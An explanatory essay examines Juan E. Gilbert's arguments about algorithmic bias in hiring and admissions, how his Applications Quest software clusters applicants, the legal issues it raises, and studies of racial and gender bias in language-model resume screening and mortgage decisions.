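# Juan E. Gilbert on algorithmic bias in hiring and automated decisions

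## What does Gilbert think goes wrong when people are selected?

Juan E. Gilbert is an American computer scientist at the University of Florida who works on bias in artificial intelligence (AI), voting technology, and software for choosing among applicants. According to his curriculum vitae, he earned his doctorate at the University of Cincinnati in 2000, taught at Auburn and Clemson, moved to Florida in 2014, and chaired its computer science department from 2015 to 2025. He directs the Computing for Social Good Lab, which studies subjects including elections, learning technology, privacy, accessibility, and fairness in AI (University of Florida, *Celebrated researcher Juan Gilbert awarded NAAI membership*, 2026). In 2023 President Joe Biden gave him the National Medal of Technology and Innovation, largely for designing a voting machine that people with and without disabilities could both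 use.

Gilbert's field is human-centered computing, which means designing and evaluating technology together with the people it affects. He told the programmer Scott Hanselman on ACM ByteCast (2024), a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery, that his lab finds a problem, designs a solution with the people who have a stake in it, builds it, and evaluates it with those same people. The problems often come from the news. When Gilbert found his students upset about drivers being shot at traffic stops, the lab built an app that lets a driver and an officer talk by video before the officer walks up to the car.

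Algorithmic bias is systematic unfairness to some people or groups in a computer system's output, and it can arise without anyone intending it. Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or recommend decisions about people, such as whom to interview or lend to. In hiring, a common example is the applicant tracking system, which searches resumes for keywords and ranks candidates against the job description, sometimes rejecting people before a human has looked at their applications. *Why Bots Shouldn't be the Hiring Tool of the Future*, published in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, cites an estimate by Charlotte Burrows, then chair of the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, that 83% of employers use some form of automated screening, which can range from a keyword filter to a scored video interview.

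Gilbert told the student newspaper The Independent Florida Alligator that fairness and bias are in the "eye of the beholder", though he thinks people recognize them when they see them in practice (*For some UF researchers, the race to build AI is outpacing efforts*, 2026).

Gilbert has said little publicly about hiring. His fullest statement is in the ByteCast interview, where it takes up a few minutes of a conversation mostly about voting, traffic stops and other inventions. In the abstract of a 2021 talk, *Equitable AI*, he lists hiring as a use for his selection software, after admissions and scholarships. The University of Florida makes a similar claim in *Juan Gilbert Honored with National Medal of Technology and Innovation*. His CV, last updated in April 2026, lists 348 invited talks. Many of the titles concern college admissions and a few concern bias in AI, but the only ones about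 hiring concern the recruitment of university faculty. He has also co-written papers on predictive policing, the use of data to forecast crime.

There is almost nothing from Gilbert on lending. None of his talk titles mentions loans or credit, and the subject doesn't come up in the ByteCast interview or in an earlier long interview about admissions. The loan example in the Alligator article is the reporter's. The University of Florida's *9 questions with Juan Gilbert*, a notice of an interview on LinkedIn, lists the topics as voting technology, AI and public safety. Any account of Gilbert's views on lending therefore has to extend his general views or rely on the 2021 review of AI bias that he wrote with Brianna Richardson, then his doctoral student.

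### More qualified people than places

Gilbert's main argument about selection starts from the fact that an employer or university with more qualified applicants than places must turn some of them away, whatever rule it uses to choose. He calls this the capacity issue, and he thinks courts and campaigners have spent decades arguing about something else.

Gilbert was already making this case in 2014, in an interview with Motherboard, Vice's technology site, published as *Behind the Color-Blind Diversity Algorithm for College Admissions*. Affirmative action is the practice of taking race or gender into account to widen access for groups that institutions had long shut out. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled on its use at the University of Michigan, and both sides claimed victory. Gilbert took this to mean that nobody had won, and wrote his selection software, Applications Quest, in response. He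 told Vice that if there were enough places for everyone who was qualified, there would be no affirmative action to fight over.

Ten years later he made the argument with a hiring example. An organization has two posts to fill and time to interview five people. A hundred apply, and 50 of them meet the minimum qualifications. (The ByteCast transcript has "150" here, but Gilbert's next figure only works with 50.) The organization has to turn away 45 qualified people before the interviews start, and Gilbert asks "which 45?" After the interviews, it will reject three more.

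In Gilbert's account, the people who lost out then look for someone to blame. They know they were qualified and want a reason, but often there isn't one specific to them. So they look at who did get in and settle on a visible difference. Gilbert said in 2014 that race is "an easy target for blame". He didn't attribute this to racism in most cases, although he acknowledged that some people are racist. He was thinking of parents whose child had worked hard for years to get into one university and who then saw places go to students who looked different.

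If that is right, banning one criterion will only shift the dispute to another. Gilbert predicted in 2014 that if courts ever ruled out race, people would start blaming preferences for athletes or for "legacies", the children of alumni. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in June 2023, though it left universities free to consider how race had affected an individual applicant's life (Ambrose, 2023). The following year Gilbert told ACM ByteCast that people were already talking about legacies, that athletes would be next, and that this would go on until somebody dealt with capacity.

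To see how much the argument explains, suppose that 10 of the 50 qualified applicants belong to some group. If the employer draws five names from a hat, everyone has a 10% chance of an interview and 45 people miss out. If the employer instead sets one interview aside for the group and draws the other four names from everybody left, 45 people still miss out, but a member's chance rises to about 17% and everyone else's falls to about 8%.

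These numbers support Gilbert's point about blame. A rejected applicant from outside the group may well blame the reserved interview, but without it their chance of an interview would have been only 10% instead of 8%. Most of the people who feel that the preference kept them from getting an interview would have missed out anyway.

Scarcity causes refusals, but the argument leaves out whether they fall unfairly on one group, which is the question that matters for algorithmic bias. In the same example, members of the group had twice the chance of everyone else, and the number of refusals didn't change. If employers have always favored that group, this is ordinary discrimination, and nobody could detect it by counting how many people the employer turned away.

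The same question matters in employment law. In testimony to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, one witness named the two existing grounds for a claim under Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer treats somebody worse because of a trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral screens out one group at a higher rate and the employer can't show a sufficient need for it. An employer with five interview slots and 50 good candidates could be liable on either ground, and the shortage of slots would not be a defense.

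I would also be wary of the word "scapegoat", which implies that the thing people blame had no part in the outcome. Race did play a part at Harvard. *American Constitutionalism*, a textbook by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, summarizes the 2023 case and reports that admissions officers considered race at all four steps of their process. Legacy preferences are also real, and a person who objects to them may be right.

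Gilbert went further on the podcast and said he could prove that the dispute was never about race, because it had reached the Supreme Court in 2003 and was back there 20 years later. This doesn't prove his point, because the law still let many universities take race into account during those 20 years, so a dispute about race would have lasted just as long. Gilbert himself stressed in 2014 that the rulings forbade preference but not consideration. The arguments people have made since 2023 are better evidence, but they are mixed. Some critics did turn to legacies, as he predicted, while others still object on the basis of race. *Get Ready for AI in the Admissions Office*, from the James G. Martin Center, a conservative education think tank, warns that administrators could use AI to "sneak" diversity past the courts.

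Gilbert's hiring example also leaves out the first screening. It begins with 50 qualified people, so a person or program has already set aside the other 50. A biased screen at that stage would shrink the pool unfairly before the capacity issue came up. The Tech Policy Lab's *Impact of AI on hiring process includes bias, team research finds* (2025) announced research on this risk by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington, who studied race and gender bias in resume screening by language models. Gilbert told Hanselman that his own software doesn't read essays or resumes and can work on applications after people have read them. That avoids one source of machine bias, but the software inherits whatever bias the human readers had.

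### Finding out by deployment

Gilbert also often says that nobody can tell in advance how AI will turn out. When Hanselman asked whether it would take people's jobs or only the dull parts of them, he replied that anyone who claims to know does not. An organization may try an idea for using AI, see it fail and have to abandon it. We can guess, he said, but "until it's actually deployed and evaluated, you just don't know".

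His example was facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with stored photographs. It got very good, and police forces started using it to find suspects. It then turned out to be less accurate for some demographic groups than for others, and it misidentified people. "They didn't know that going in," Gilbert said.

The introduction to a University at Buffalo (2024) interview with its computer scientist Ifeoma Nwogu describes how several people of color were falsely identified as criminal suspects. Some of these identifications led to wrongful arrests and charges, including for murder.

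Some of what the police "didn't know going in" was unknown only because nobody had checked. Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, has told the US Commission on Civil Rights how facial analysis software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. Defender Network, a Houston news outlet, reports that one system misclassified dark-skinned women 34% of the time and light-skinned men 0.8% of the time. These figures measure errors in classifying faces, not how often police match the wrong suspect, but they show that a researcher with a set of photographs can find a large gap in accuracy without anyone going to jail.

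Gilbert's argument is stronger for problems that no set of photographs can reveal. A false match leads to a wrongful arrest when an officer trusts it, and laboratory tests can't easily show how much officers will trust a match. Bendeck (2026), reporting on police use of facial recognition in Gainesville, the university's home city, quotes a critic who said that users think the technology is foolproof and spoke of its "veneer of infallibility". Such failures involve both people and software, and may well show up only in use.

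I find the walking away the least convincing part of his account, because organizations that have bought a system and find it useful don't necessarily drop it when somebody shows that it works worse for some people. Gainesville's police still use the technology, and a spokesman told Bendeck that the department evaluates concerns about racial profiling and bias once a year. Defender Network reported that Houston's city council approved a $178,000 contract that gave the police a 64-camera network with facial recognition, and that civil rights advocates raised concerns afterwards.

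Gilbert was describing how people learn about AI, not recommending that they try it on the public first. He also told The Independent Florida Alligator that bias in some domains is severe because it has "real world consequences". But he didn't say in either interview who should bear the risk while a system is being tried out, or how much harm should be enough to stop it.

Gilbert is more careful in practice than in his remarks on the podcast. At the time of that interview, only the university's own police department had the traffic-stop app, and he was offering pilots to others. With Applications Quest, he has asked institutions for the previous year's applications and compared the software's choices with those the committee had already made, so the test can't deprive any applicant of a place.

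This seems to me a much better model for hiring, because the harm is hard to see. Someone the police wrongly arrest knows that something has gone wrong, but a job applicant gets the same short email whether the refusal was unfair or just bad luck. In Gilbert's example, 45 qualified people get that email even if the system is fair. An employer could run a biased system for years without finding out, unless somebody compared the refusals group by group. The employer can make that comparison on old applications, before the system has turned anyone down.

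## How does Applications Quest choose, and can it be used for hiring?

Gilbert's program, Applications Quest, offers a way to decide which 45 qualified people to turn away. It recommends applicants who differ from one another in as many ways as possible. He calls the result holistic diversity, meaning variety across many attributes at once, with no preference for any of them.

Two 2003 Supreme Court rulings on admissions at the University of Michigan prompted Applications Quest. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy summarized them in a notice for a talk by Gilbert around 2008. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the Court upheld the law school's policy by 5 to 4. In *Gratz v. Bollinger*, it ruled 6 to 3 against the undergraduate system, which gave some applicants points for race. Together, the rulings allowed universities to consider race when reviewing a whole application but not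 to give it a fixed value.

Reviewing whole applications costs money. Mason (2004), in *Computer program tackles diversity in college admissions*, reported that Michigan spent $1.8 million and hired five full-time counselors and 16 seasonal readers to review each of about 20,000 applications twice. According to The EDU Ledger's *Programming for Diversity*, Gilbert worried that other universities would back away from diversity because of the expense or the risk of a lawsuit.

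He also thought human review was too subjective to defend in court. In *An Investigation of Computational Holistic Evaluation of Admissions Applications*, Gilbert and Lewis (2008) propose a test in which two teams of trained admissions officers each fill 20 places from the same 200 qualified applications. If nobody can guarantee that both teams will pick the same 20 applicants, the process isn't reproducible, and no officer can prove that race didn't decide the outcome.

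### From applications to recommendations

Staff first read the applications and decide who is qualified. Gilbert and Lewis advise them to leave race, gender and national origin out of that decision. Staff then choose which attributes to enter into Applications Quest. These can include grades, major, hometown, race, gender and readers' ratings of the essays.

The program compares every qualified application with every other one and scores the difference between them from 0% (identical) to 100%. With 127 applicants, it makes 8,001 comparisons. It then sorts similar applications into clusters and recommends the most unusual one from each cluster. In 2004, according to Mason, Gilbert still left the choice within a cluster to the admissions officers.

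Gilbert and Lewis describe the scale but not the formula behind it. In the software's original design, numbers such as grade averages run from 0 to 1, and the program squares the difference between two applicants' values. Categories such as major or race count as 0 if the applicants match and 1 if they don't. The program forms clusters either by merging the most similar applications or by repeatedly splitting the pool around the two least similar.

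Gilbert later patented another way to handle categories. The main claims, listed in RPX's *Nominal population metric*, describe a "coverage percentage" for each pair of values, which a computer calculates by comparing the members of the pool. With such a measure, the difference between a physics major and an economics major could depend on how many of each had applied.

### Six applicants for three interviews

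Suppose six qualified people apply for a job and the employer has time to interview three. Staff enter four attributes. This example simplifies the real program to keep the arithmetic short. All four attributes are categories here, and each mismatch adds 25 points to the difference between two people. The "most unusual" applicant in a cluster is simplified to mean the one with the highest average difference from the other five applicants in the pool.

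| Applicant | Degree | Came from | State | Gender | Average difference | Average difference without gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | Computing | University | Florida | Woman | 65% | 53% |
| Ben | Computing | University | Florida | Man | 45% | 53% |
| Carl | Computing | Military | Florida | Man | 60% | 73% |
| Dan | Statistics | University | Ohio | Man | 55% | 67% |
| Ed | Statistics | University | Texas | Man | 60% | 73% |
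| Finn | Design | Another career | Ohio | Man | 75% | 93% |

Ava and Ben differ only in gender, so they are 25% different. Ava and Finn have nothing in common, so they are 100% different. The program merges the most similar people until three clusters remain: Ava, Ben and Carl; Dan and Ed; and Finn on his own. It recommends Ava, Ed and Finn. On average those three are 83% different from one another, compared with 60% for all six applicants.

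Finn was certain of an interview because nobody else was in his cluster, while Ava, Ben and Carl had to compete for one. If someone very similar to Finn had also applied, he could have lost his place even though nothing about him had changed.

Gilbert told Mason that Michigan could have sat down with the woman who sued it, pulled up her cluster and explained why others in it got in ahead of her. In this example, the explanation for Ben would be that he was too similar to everybody else. That reason is clear and the employer can check it, but Ben may not think it is a good one.

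### What the trials measured

Gilbert and Lewis tested Applications Quest on a summer research program in science and engineering for minority students at a large university in the Southeast. The organizers had opened the summer program to all races after legal challenges to similar programs. In the first year, 127 qualified people applied for 50 places. About 85% were African or African-American, 6.3% were White and 81.1% were women. All had a grade point average of at least 3.0.

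The measure of success was the difference index, the average difference between applications. It was 57.0% for the whole pool and 62.3% for the 50 people the program recommended. The next year 176 people applied, and the index was 29.1% for the pool and 39.23% for the recommended 50.

These gains are real but easy to overrate. If the organizers had drawn 50 names at random many times, the average index would have matched the whole pool's. The study therefore shows that Applications Quest beats a lottery on the index Gilbert designed the program to raise, but it doesn't compare the program with a committee.

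The index also depends heavily on what staff enter. It fell by almost half between the two years, and Gilbert and Lewis say this was because the second year's applications had different attributes. Far more White students applied that year, so the pool, which had been 85% Black, was probably more racially mixed even though its index was lower. An employer couldn't use the index to compare two years, or two firms, unless the attributes were the same.

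Other tests did involve committees. *A Study of Admissions Software for Achieving Diversity* (Gilbert and Johnson, 2013) describes work with a major Southern research university, called "Experiment University" in the paper, using requirements set by the university's own committee. Gilbert and Johnson report that the program recommended a more diverse group than the committee had, with the same level of academic achievement and in a fraction of the time. Gilbert, Roth and colleagues (2018) reported a similar result in a conference session, *Applications Quest*, from a pilot in which the University of Florida's admissions office used the program to review scholarship applications. Gilbert told Vice in 2014 that he had compared the software with committees more than 30 times, and that its choices were more diverse every time and equal in academic level.

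The program's record of 30 out of 30 is unsurprising, because it is designed to maximize Gilbert's index and a committee isn't trying to. The finding on academic level is more informative, since it counters the common objection that diversity must lower quality. However, Gilbert invented the software and took part in all these studies. They measured applicants' records on entry, and none of the reported results covers how the chosen people did afterwards, which an employer would most want to know.

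Penn's interim dean of admissions, Eric Kaplan, raised a related objection in The Daily Pennsylvanian's *A goal of diversity, without litigation* (2008). He doubted that software could make the very fine distinctions his office had to make among extraordinary applicants. Applications Quest isn't designed to make them. It measures how much applicants differ without judging which are better, so an unusually low grade can make someone stand out as much as an unusually high one. The quality of the applicants it selects therefore depends on the minimum standards people set beforehand.

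### From a freshman class to a vacancy

The Princeton CITP notice listed hiring among the uses of Applications Quest, and Gilbert described that use again on ACM ByteCast in 2024. The steps are the same as in admissions. In his example of 50 qualified applicants for five interviews, the program would recommend which five to interview.

Unlike most hiring software, such as resume screeners, Applications Quest compares applicants with one another instead of with the job description. It therefore can't reject a good engineer for leaving out a keyword, but it also can't identify the best engineer among the 50.

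A university fills hundreds of places at once and can reasonably care about the mix, but an employer often has only one vacancy, so there is no group of hires to make diverse. If the program were used to recommend one person, it would put all six applicants in the example into one cluster and pick Finn only because he is the least like the others. Applications Quest makes more sense for choosing whom to interview, as Gilbert suggests, or for hiring many trainees at once.

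In 2004, Mason described a different use for employers. They could add a fake application from an ideal candidate to the pool and interview the people who landed in the same cluster. The employer would then be using the method to find similarity instead of difference. If the ideal candidate resembled the firm's current staff in hometown, college or gender, this would favor applicants like them. Mason didn't attribute the idea to Gilbert, who the article said was focused on campus diversity.

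### Does any attribute get preference?

Gilbert told Vice that he could prove that the software treated all attributes equally. He is right in the sense that the program has no rule favoring women or any race. It favors whatever is rare in the pool, so if Ava had been the only man among five women, the same arithmetic would have helped him.

Somebody still has to choose to weight the attributes equally. Mason reported that users could give an attribute extra weight, though Gilbert recommended against it. Users can also do this without changing the weights, by entering attributes that overlap. If staff enter hometown, state and high school, for example, they count geography three times.

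Categories also count for more than numbers, at least in the original design. Suppose that grade averages in a pool run from 3.0 to 4.0. Applicants with 3.4 and 3.6 are 0.2 apart on the program's scale, which becomes 0.04 when squared. A difference in race counts as 1, which is 25 times as much. Race will therefore usually separate applicants more than grades do, even though both have the same nominal weight.

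Gilbert also argues that race doesn't decide the outcome. "You can actually prove that race is not the deciding factor," he told The Daily Pennsylvanian, calling it just one criterion among others. That may be true of a group of recommendations as a whole, but race could still decide the outcome for one person in it. In the example, gender is only one of four attributes, yet it decides who gets the first interview. When staff leave it out, the clusters stay the same, but Carl becomes the most unusual person in his cluster and takes Ava's place.

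### The 2023 ruling and Title VII

The legal case for the software rested on Gilbert's view in 2014 that the courts let universities consider race as long as they didn't give preference based on it. The courts had been somewhat more permissive. Posselt (2018) describes race as a permissible "plus factor" in policies narrowly tailored to achieve diversity, and a plus factor is a kind of preference. Gilbert's wording better fits state laws such as Michigan's ban on racial and gender preferences, which voters passed in 2006.

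The Supreme Court removed most of that room in its 2023 ruling, *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, which also covered the University of North Carolina. Harvard had argued that race could help some applicants without counting against others. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that admissions are zero-sum, so an advantage for some applicants disadvantages the rest. This is close to Gilbert's own point about capacity, and it counts against the software, because with only three interviews to give out, helping Ava reduces Carl's chances.

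Roberts also criticized the racial categories as crude, since one like "Asian" covers people with very different backgrounds. Lisa Zhu, a student leader at Penn, had similarly complained to The Daily Pennsylvanian in 2008 that Applications Quest dealt with diversity only "on a macro level". The exception for an applicant's own experience of race applies only if the university ties that experience to something like courage or determination. A program that checks whether two boxes match can't make that connection the way a person reading an essay can.

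The 2023 ruling was about universities. Employers have to follow Title VII, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. It forbids refusing to hire applicants on those grounds, and also classifying them on those grounds in ways that could deprive them of opportunities, so using the program only to choose interviewees doesn't avoid the problem. In 1991, Congress added that an employer breaks the law if one of these traits was a motivating factor in a decision, even when other factors played a part, so it is a poor defense to say that the trait was "just one criterion."

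Carl would have a strong case, because the program would have picked him if he were a woman with the same record. His average difference would have risen to 75% and Ava's would have fallen to 60%. Gilbert values the software because anybody can reproduce its decisions, and Carl's lawyer could reproduce this one. The employer could do the same to defend itself against Ben, whom the program would have passed over whether or not it considered gender. Proof that the result would have been the same limits what a court can award under Title VII, but it doesn't make the use of gender lawful.

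The Supreme Court allowed exceptions in 1979 and 1987, when it let employers adopt voluntary plans to correct a marked imbalance in jobs traditionally closed to a group. A general wish for a varied set of interviewees is a much weaker legal ground. Roger Clegg, whose Center for Equal Opportunity opposed affirmative action, told The Daily Pennsylvanian in 2008 that the software had legal problems because it used race explicitly. He appears to be right about employers who enter race into it today.

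On ACM ByteCast in 2024, Gilbert responded to the ruling by arguing that the software addresses capacity and that holistic diversity comes "as a side effect". But a shortage of places is no defense to a discrimination claim, and a lottery would be enough if capacity were the only concern. His response is also hard to reconcile with his other descriptions of the work. In the October 2025 version of his CV, Gilbert (2025) writes that he clusters applications "in order to increase holistic diversity".

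### Leaving race and gender out

The software does not require race or gender as inputs. Gilbert told Vice that the institution decides which attributes to use, which can include legacy status or being the first in the family to attend college. An employer could enter only training, work history and region, and the program would select interviewees who differ in those attributes.

The result might not be diverse in race or gender. In the example, all three interviews go to men once gender is removed. In a larger pool, other attributes may overlap with race enough to preserve some racial diversity, but such substitutes can be inefficient. Ellison and Pathak (2016), in *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, studied Chicago's selective public high schools, which had replaced racial quotas with a system based on where applicants lived. They found that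 the schools gave up more in entrance scores than they would have needed to if they had considered race directly.

Staff also can't pick attributes to get a racial result. Roberts warned universities against doing indirectly what the ruling forbids them to do directly, and an employer who selects by neighborhood because it tracks race is still selecting by race. According to The EDU Ledger's *Getting to Know Dr. Juan A. Gilbert*, admissions officers who had seen the program's clusters could "adjust the variables and regroup the students". An employer who kept doing that until the gender balance looked right would be creating evidence of discriminatory intent.

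The Florida scholarship pilot may be the closest thing to a trial without race, since the state had moved away from racial preferences in 1999. But the summary by Gilbert and colleagues doesn't list the attributes that staff entered or give the racial and gender mix of the recommended students. An employer could test the program by running it on old applications without race or gender, then counting how many women and how many people of each race it recommended and comparing those counts with the numbers its own managers had chosen to interview.

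## Where does bias enter a hiring or lending system?

Richardson and Gilbert (2021) write in *A Framework for Fairness* that the first recorded case of algorithmic bias happened at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s the vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, began writing a program to do the first screening of applications. He studied how he and his colleagues chose people for interview, and adjusted the program until its scores tracked theirs. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that he also hoped to make the process fairer by giving every applicant the same evaluation. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

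The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and women lost three points on average. In December 1986 two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 British Medical Journal editorial on the case reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or origin.

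Richardson and Gilbert get the outline right but some details wrong. They describe a discrimination suit, but the commission investigated and then chose not to serve a formal notice on the school. They also say the commission's "ruling" set a precedent, though no court decided the case, and they leave out the program's penalty for women. The editorial gives the program's figure of 90 to 95% as a correlation with the selection panel's gradings, meaning that the two sets of scores rose and fell together. But Richardson and Gilbert call it a "similarity", and IEEE Spectrum treats it as how often the program and the panel agreed.

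### Copying the selectors

Whichever it was, the figure was a poor measure of fairness. The panel was biased and the program copied its bias, "merely reflecting that already in the system", as the editorial put it. Even a fair panel would have agreed with the program most of the time. If the program wrongly refused 60 people and gave their interviews to 60 others, it would have differed from a fair panel on 120 of the 2,000 applicants and agreed on the other 94%.

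Gilbert's comments on the severity of bias appeared in April 2026, when The Independent Florida Alligator retold this story. His view that people recognize unfairness when they see it in practice only partly fits what happened at St George's. The two lecturers recognized the bias, but an internal review had already found the rules about names and birthplaces, and Franglen had assured the reviewers that the rules came from past admissions data and would have only a marginal effect.

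Richardson and Gilbert borrow the term "neutrality fallacy" for the mistaken belief that a machine is free of the human bias in its data. At St George's, many staff did not know what the program contained, and IEEE Spectrum reports that many regarded it as unquestionable. The fallacy therefore caused harm both when the school trusted the old decisions enough to automate them and when people stopped checking the results.

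### Three ways in

Richardson and Gilbert sort the sources of bias into pre-existing bias, technical bias and what they call emerging bias. The scheme comes from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 work on computer systems.

Pre-existing bias comes from people and institutions and usually reaches a system through its data. In 2018, Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that downgraded women's resumes. The Alligator reports that the tool did this because the company had trained it on mostly men's resumes. The labels in the data can also be biased. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, point out that stereotypes about competence can lower supervisors' ratings of women and Black employees. An employer who trains a program to find people like its highest-rated staff will pass those stereotypes on.

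Bias can also enter through sampling. Richardson and Gilbert don't give a lending example, but a bank, for instance, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it used to refuse most applicants from one neighborhood, it has few repayment records from there, so its model is trained on little evidence that the refusals were a mistake.

They also put proxies under this heading. A proxy is data that indirectly reveals a protected trait, as surnames did at St George's. Fabris and colleagues add less obvious ones, such as the languages on a resume, which can reveal a migration background. A preference for short commutes can also work against some racial groups, because past discrimination shaped where people live.

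Technical bias comes from the model or the statistics, and can appear even when the original decisions were fair. One of Richardson and Gilbert's examples is Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups produces a pattern that isn't true of any of them. To illustrate with hiring, suppose an engineering department hires half of its applicants and a personnel department hires a tenth, and both treat men and women alike. Eighty men and 20 women apply to engineering, while 20 men and 80 women apply to personnel. The firm hires 42% of the men and 18% of the women. A program trained on the combined records, with no data on which department each person applied to, would learn to rate men higher than women.

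Emerging bias appears once people start using the system. It can occur when a system is used on a different population from the one it was built for. For example, a bank might build a credit model on salaried workers and then use it on seasonal workers, who earn their income in a few months of the year. It can also occur when users trust the output too much. Richardson and Gilbert describe an experiment with a simulated flight task in which people followed an automated aid's recommendation even when it contradicted their training. A recruiter with a hundred resumes to get through could easily follow a ranked list in the same way.

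These categories overlap. Richardson and Gilbert put the choice of features, the pieces of information a model uses, under both pre-existing and technical bias, and St George's had all three kinds. The scheme is more useful as a list of places to look for bias than as a way to sort cases. The Alligator article has a similar division into data, design and context, but it comes from Ray Opoku, a data scientist and adjunct professor at the University of Florida, not from Gilbert.

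### Why hiding race can hide the problem

Taking race and sex out of the data, the natural response to St George's, can make it harder to find the proxies. Richardson and Gilbert give this warning about rules that restrict access to such data. Suppose that a lender never records race and refuses 40% of applicants in one postcode and 20% everywhere else. The reason might be income, or the postcode might be standing in for race. To find out, the lender would have to compare Black and white applicants with similar finances, which it can't do without knowing their race.

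The commission faced this problem in 1988. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools, as 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster. But nobody could say whether either figure was fair without knowing the share among applicants, and the form didn't ask about racial origin. The commission recommended adding a question on it, which the editorial called ironic because protecting minorities would now require identifying them.

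American mortgage lenders already have a way around the dilemma. They collect data on protected groups for later analysis but may not use it when deciding on a loan.

### Names on resumes

Two recent experiments, neither by Gilbert, measured how much language models respond to race. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) studied resume screening in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They took 554 real resumes and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and varied the first names on the resumes to suggest Black or white men or women. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans.

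They tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. For each job they took the 10% of resumes closest to the description and checked whether the groups appeared at equal rates. The models significantly favored white names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. They favored men's names in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. In direct comparisons between Black men and white men, the models never favored Black men.

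The results depended heavily on how common the names were. To mirror the American population, Wilson and Caliskan had chosen white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black names. Matching the names differently could reverse which race the models favored in most cases. Some of the apparent racial preference may therefore be a preference for familiar names. If so, applicants with unfamiliar names would still be at a disadvantage, but developers would need to fix a different problem.

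In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) went back to the data and noted that the 85.1% figure measures how often the models favored white names, but not by how much. They had one model pick 50 resumes at a time and compared the selection rates of white and Black men. On average, the lower rate was 76% of the higher one. This ratio fell below 80%, a common warning line for discrimination, in 55% of cases.

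Chance alone produces gaps of that kind. If 50 names were drawn at random from two large groups of equal size, the lower selection rate would average about 81% of the higher one and would fall below 80% almost half the time. The comparison is rough because the experiment used many copies of each resume, but it suggests that the typical gap on a single shortlist was modest. Chance can't explain the direction of the gaps, however, because it would favor Black names as often as white ones. Even a small gap that nearly always favors the same group could deprive many people of interviews if thousands of employers used the same model.

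Newer models may do better, at least on gender. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) is a resume-screening audit of 13 chat models. The largest gap between men and women was 5.8 percentage points, for Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024. The four models released in 2026 all had gaps below 0.7 points.

Removing names wouldn't solve the whole problem. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in a Brookings Institution article, point out that Amazon's tool penalized graduates of all-women's colleges. A college is a proxy for gender in that case, but it is also part of an applicant's qualifications, so an employer can't simply delete it.

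### Race on mortgage applications

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), mainly from Lehigh University, described the lending experiment in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, labeling the applicant Black or white and assigning one of three credit scores. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

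The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants, an effect about as large as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. It also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Among applicants with low credit scores, the approval gap widened to 13.3 percentage points. Seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were less consistent on approvals, and one approved everyone. All seven suggested higher rates for Black applicants.

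Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" closed the approval gap and cut the gap in interest rates by about 60%. A lender that checked only approvals would have missed the remaining gap in rates.

Lenders are unlikely to put race in the prompt, and Bowen and colleagues don't expect them to use off-the-shelf chatbots for underwriting. A more realistic test replaced the race label with a name. Distinctively Black names lowered approvals by 1.3 points and raised interest rates by 0.10 points. Replacing the label with a city produced a smaller difference in interest rates and no clear difference in approvals. Both proxies had much weaker effects than the label.

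Another result suggests that hiding race from the model can help. In slides on the same research, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report a test on 1,000 real loans. Among borrowers with similar credit scores, debts and loan-to-value ratios, the model suggested rates 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers when it was given their race. Without that information, the difference was 0.06 points, small enough to be chance.

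Those comparisons take the credit score as given. In *As AI takes the helm of decision making, signs of perpetuating historic biases emerge*, Bowen told Gross (2024) that discrimination in jobs and housing can affect the score, and that a zip code can reflect the effects of redlining, the old practice of restricting loans in poor and nonwhite neighborhoods.

Evidence from actual lending suggests less bias. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper on the Philadelphia Fed's website, finds that race-blind underwriting software approves minority applicants less often, but that differences in financial risk explain most of the gap in lenders' denials. The remaining gap is only 1 to 2 percentage points, and risk factors missing from the data explain at least some of it. This doesn't contradict Bowen, because a lender can treat two people with the same credit score alike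 even when the scores reflect unequal treatment earlier in life. Whether the lender should have to correct for that is a question about fairness that the data can't settle.

### Bias in Applications Quest

Gilbert's own software avoids the mistake made at St George's. It doesn't learn from past decisions, so prejudice in earlier hiring can't enter through training data.

Bias can still enter when staff choose the attributes. Hometown and college, for example, may be proxies for race and class. Because Applications Quest favors whatever is rare in the pool, staff who choose these attributes could unintentionally give one group an advantage, and which group benefits could change from one vacancy to the next. At St George's, by contrast, a foreign birthplace always lowered the score.

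The technical choices matter too, especially the original design's choice to give categories more weight than numbers. Once the program is in use, applicants may learn to game it, which Richardson and Gilbert list among the emerging biases. A program that rewards rarity gives people a reason to emphasize whatever is unusual about them, and applicants with a well-informed career adviser would probably learn this first.

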